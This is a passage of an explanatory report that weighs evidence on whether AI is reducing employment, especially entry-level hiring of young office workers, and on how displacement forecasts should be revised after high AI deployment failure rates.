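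They find no widespread displacement. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. For example, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

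The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and base pay changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use usage data from Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Among the youngest workers, employment declines are associated only with AI doing the task. Among workers over 40, AI helping with the task is associated with slightly faster employment growth. This fits the idea that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through experience.

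The 19% gap affects a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The 21-point difference in growth therefore amounts to less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. One rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, and higher rates make companies less willing to expand. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction jobs, for example, depend heavily on rates but have little exposure to AI. However, the available data do not distinguish young workers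 from older ones, and young workers may be more sensitive to rates.

The timing is hard to explain by AI alone. In the simple comparison, young people's employment in exposed occupations starts to fall behind soon after ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have done much with it. When the researchers adjust for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to the exact method after the researchers improved their data.

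Education is a more serious problem. In a second sample, of firms with records since 2018, employment growth for young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the difference to 9.1 points, which is only weakly significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant.

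This does not rule out an effect from AI. The exposed occupations are largely the ones that need degrees, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. But something else may have hurt graduates at the same time, such as the long-term oversupply that Levanon points to. An oversupply would make it harder for each graduate to find an office job, but it would not by itself reduce the number who have one, so it can't be the only cause of the fall in employment.

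The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. However, it kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which would not be expected if interest rates were the cause. AI probably caused some of the gap, but the data can't show whether it caused most of it.

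### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look for an effect of AI on new graduates' employment. They reasoned that summer 2026 might be the first in which enough companies used AI to affect new graduates noticeably. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

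Both this result and the ADP gap could be accurate. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop doesn't count toward employment in the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll records, so it could miss a moderate change.

Danish records allow researchers to link AI use and pay more closely. For the Danish study that Storm cited, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024. They matched the answers to official data on earnings and hours, then compared how these changed after AI chatbots arrived for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect, and the estimates in their 2025 paper rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but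 it provides little information about the agents of 2026. A study of people with jobs may also miss a fall in the hiring of newcomers.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, tracks the mix of occupations instead. It measures the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix at the starting date. In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues compared the years since ChatGPT's release with the early years of office computers and of the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in the internet's early years, and the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT's release. Even a complete stop in hiring junior programmers would barely change this measure, because they are a small share of all workers.

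*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, suggests, however, that companies have adjusted pay instead of jobs. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy AI use, and the lowest earners lost the most. They estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Their data combine workers of all ages and end before most of 2026's improvements in AI, so they could easily miss a fall in entry-level hiring. Wages for low-paid service work also depend on many things besides AI.

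Workers' reports suggest that direct replacement is uncommon. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon and conducted around the start of August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. If the 3% holds for all 160 million employees, that is still nearly 5 million jobs lost in three years. But workers may not know why their employer let them go, and they cannot report losing a job that a company decided not to advertise.

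### The missing white-collar jobs

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, tried to count those unadvertised jobs. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its trend from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think most of the missing jobs come from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

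The 1.5 million gap depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have stayed on its old path. If it would have grown by 100,000 fewer jobs a year after 2019 for other reasons, the gap would be about 700,000 smaller. The fall of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is better evidence that something changed, though not that AI caused the change.

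The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell from its peak, but a correction would only bring it back to its old path, not 1.5 million below it. Interest rates and companies cutting too far could each account for some of the rest.

Evidence from job advertisements points a little more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertised jobs in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share across the wider economy had hardly changed. But these industries may have been the ones that over-hired juniors in 2021 and 2022, which would have raised the average.

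Office sectors have kept increasing their output while employing fewer people. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in finance, information, and professional and business services had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, after growing by an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. Levanon credits these sectors with much of the recent growth in national productivity. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) attributes the change to corrections after the pandemic, streamlining, and automation, including AI. Cutting staff a company never needed also raises output per worker, so the productivity gain does not show which of the three causes mattered most.

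Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 0.9% of American employment. Under the formula's middle assumptions, we would expect a shortfall of that size if about 11% of deployments had succeeded. The employment data are therefore consistent with surveys that report high failure rates.

### Revising a forecast after a high failure rate

Suppose a forecaster using the middle assumptions expects half of all deployments to succeed in 2026 and 70% by 2030, then learns that the current success rate is 25%. How the forecaster should revise the forecast depends on whether companies and AI developers can fix what is going wrong.

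| Gross displacement | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast (50%, 70%, 70% succeed) | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Failures are temporary (25%, 50%, 70%) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Failures are lasting (25%, 25%, 25%) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

If the failures are temporary, the forecaster should predict the same total job displacement, but later. A forecast for a fixed date, such as Forrester's for 2030, should still be lower, because some of the displacement will now happen after that date. The forecaster should also cut the eventual total only if the failures reflect lasting limits, such as tasks that AI will never do reliably enough to make checking its work worthwhile.

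For AI in 2026, forecasters should probably revise mainly the timing. OpenAI's estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so a project's failure with 2024 models is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Some obstacles may last longer, including customers who want to deal with a person and jobs that exist mainly so that someone takes responsibility. A forecaster who thinks such work makes up a quarter of what now counts as exposed should reduce exposure from 40% to 30%, which lowers displacement by a quarter at any success rate.

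Later displacement is not necessarily easier to absorb. If the success rate stays at 25% for several years and then rises to 70% within two, the additional 3.8% of work disappears in those two years, equivalent to about 3 million American jobs a year. Spread over eight years, the same change would amount to about 750,000 jobs a year, and employers could make more of the cuts by not replacing people who retire or resign.

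Surveys of AI projects should affect job forecasts least for young office workers, because employers can stop hiring graduates before any project succeeds. Hiring rates by age and occupation are a much better guide for this group.
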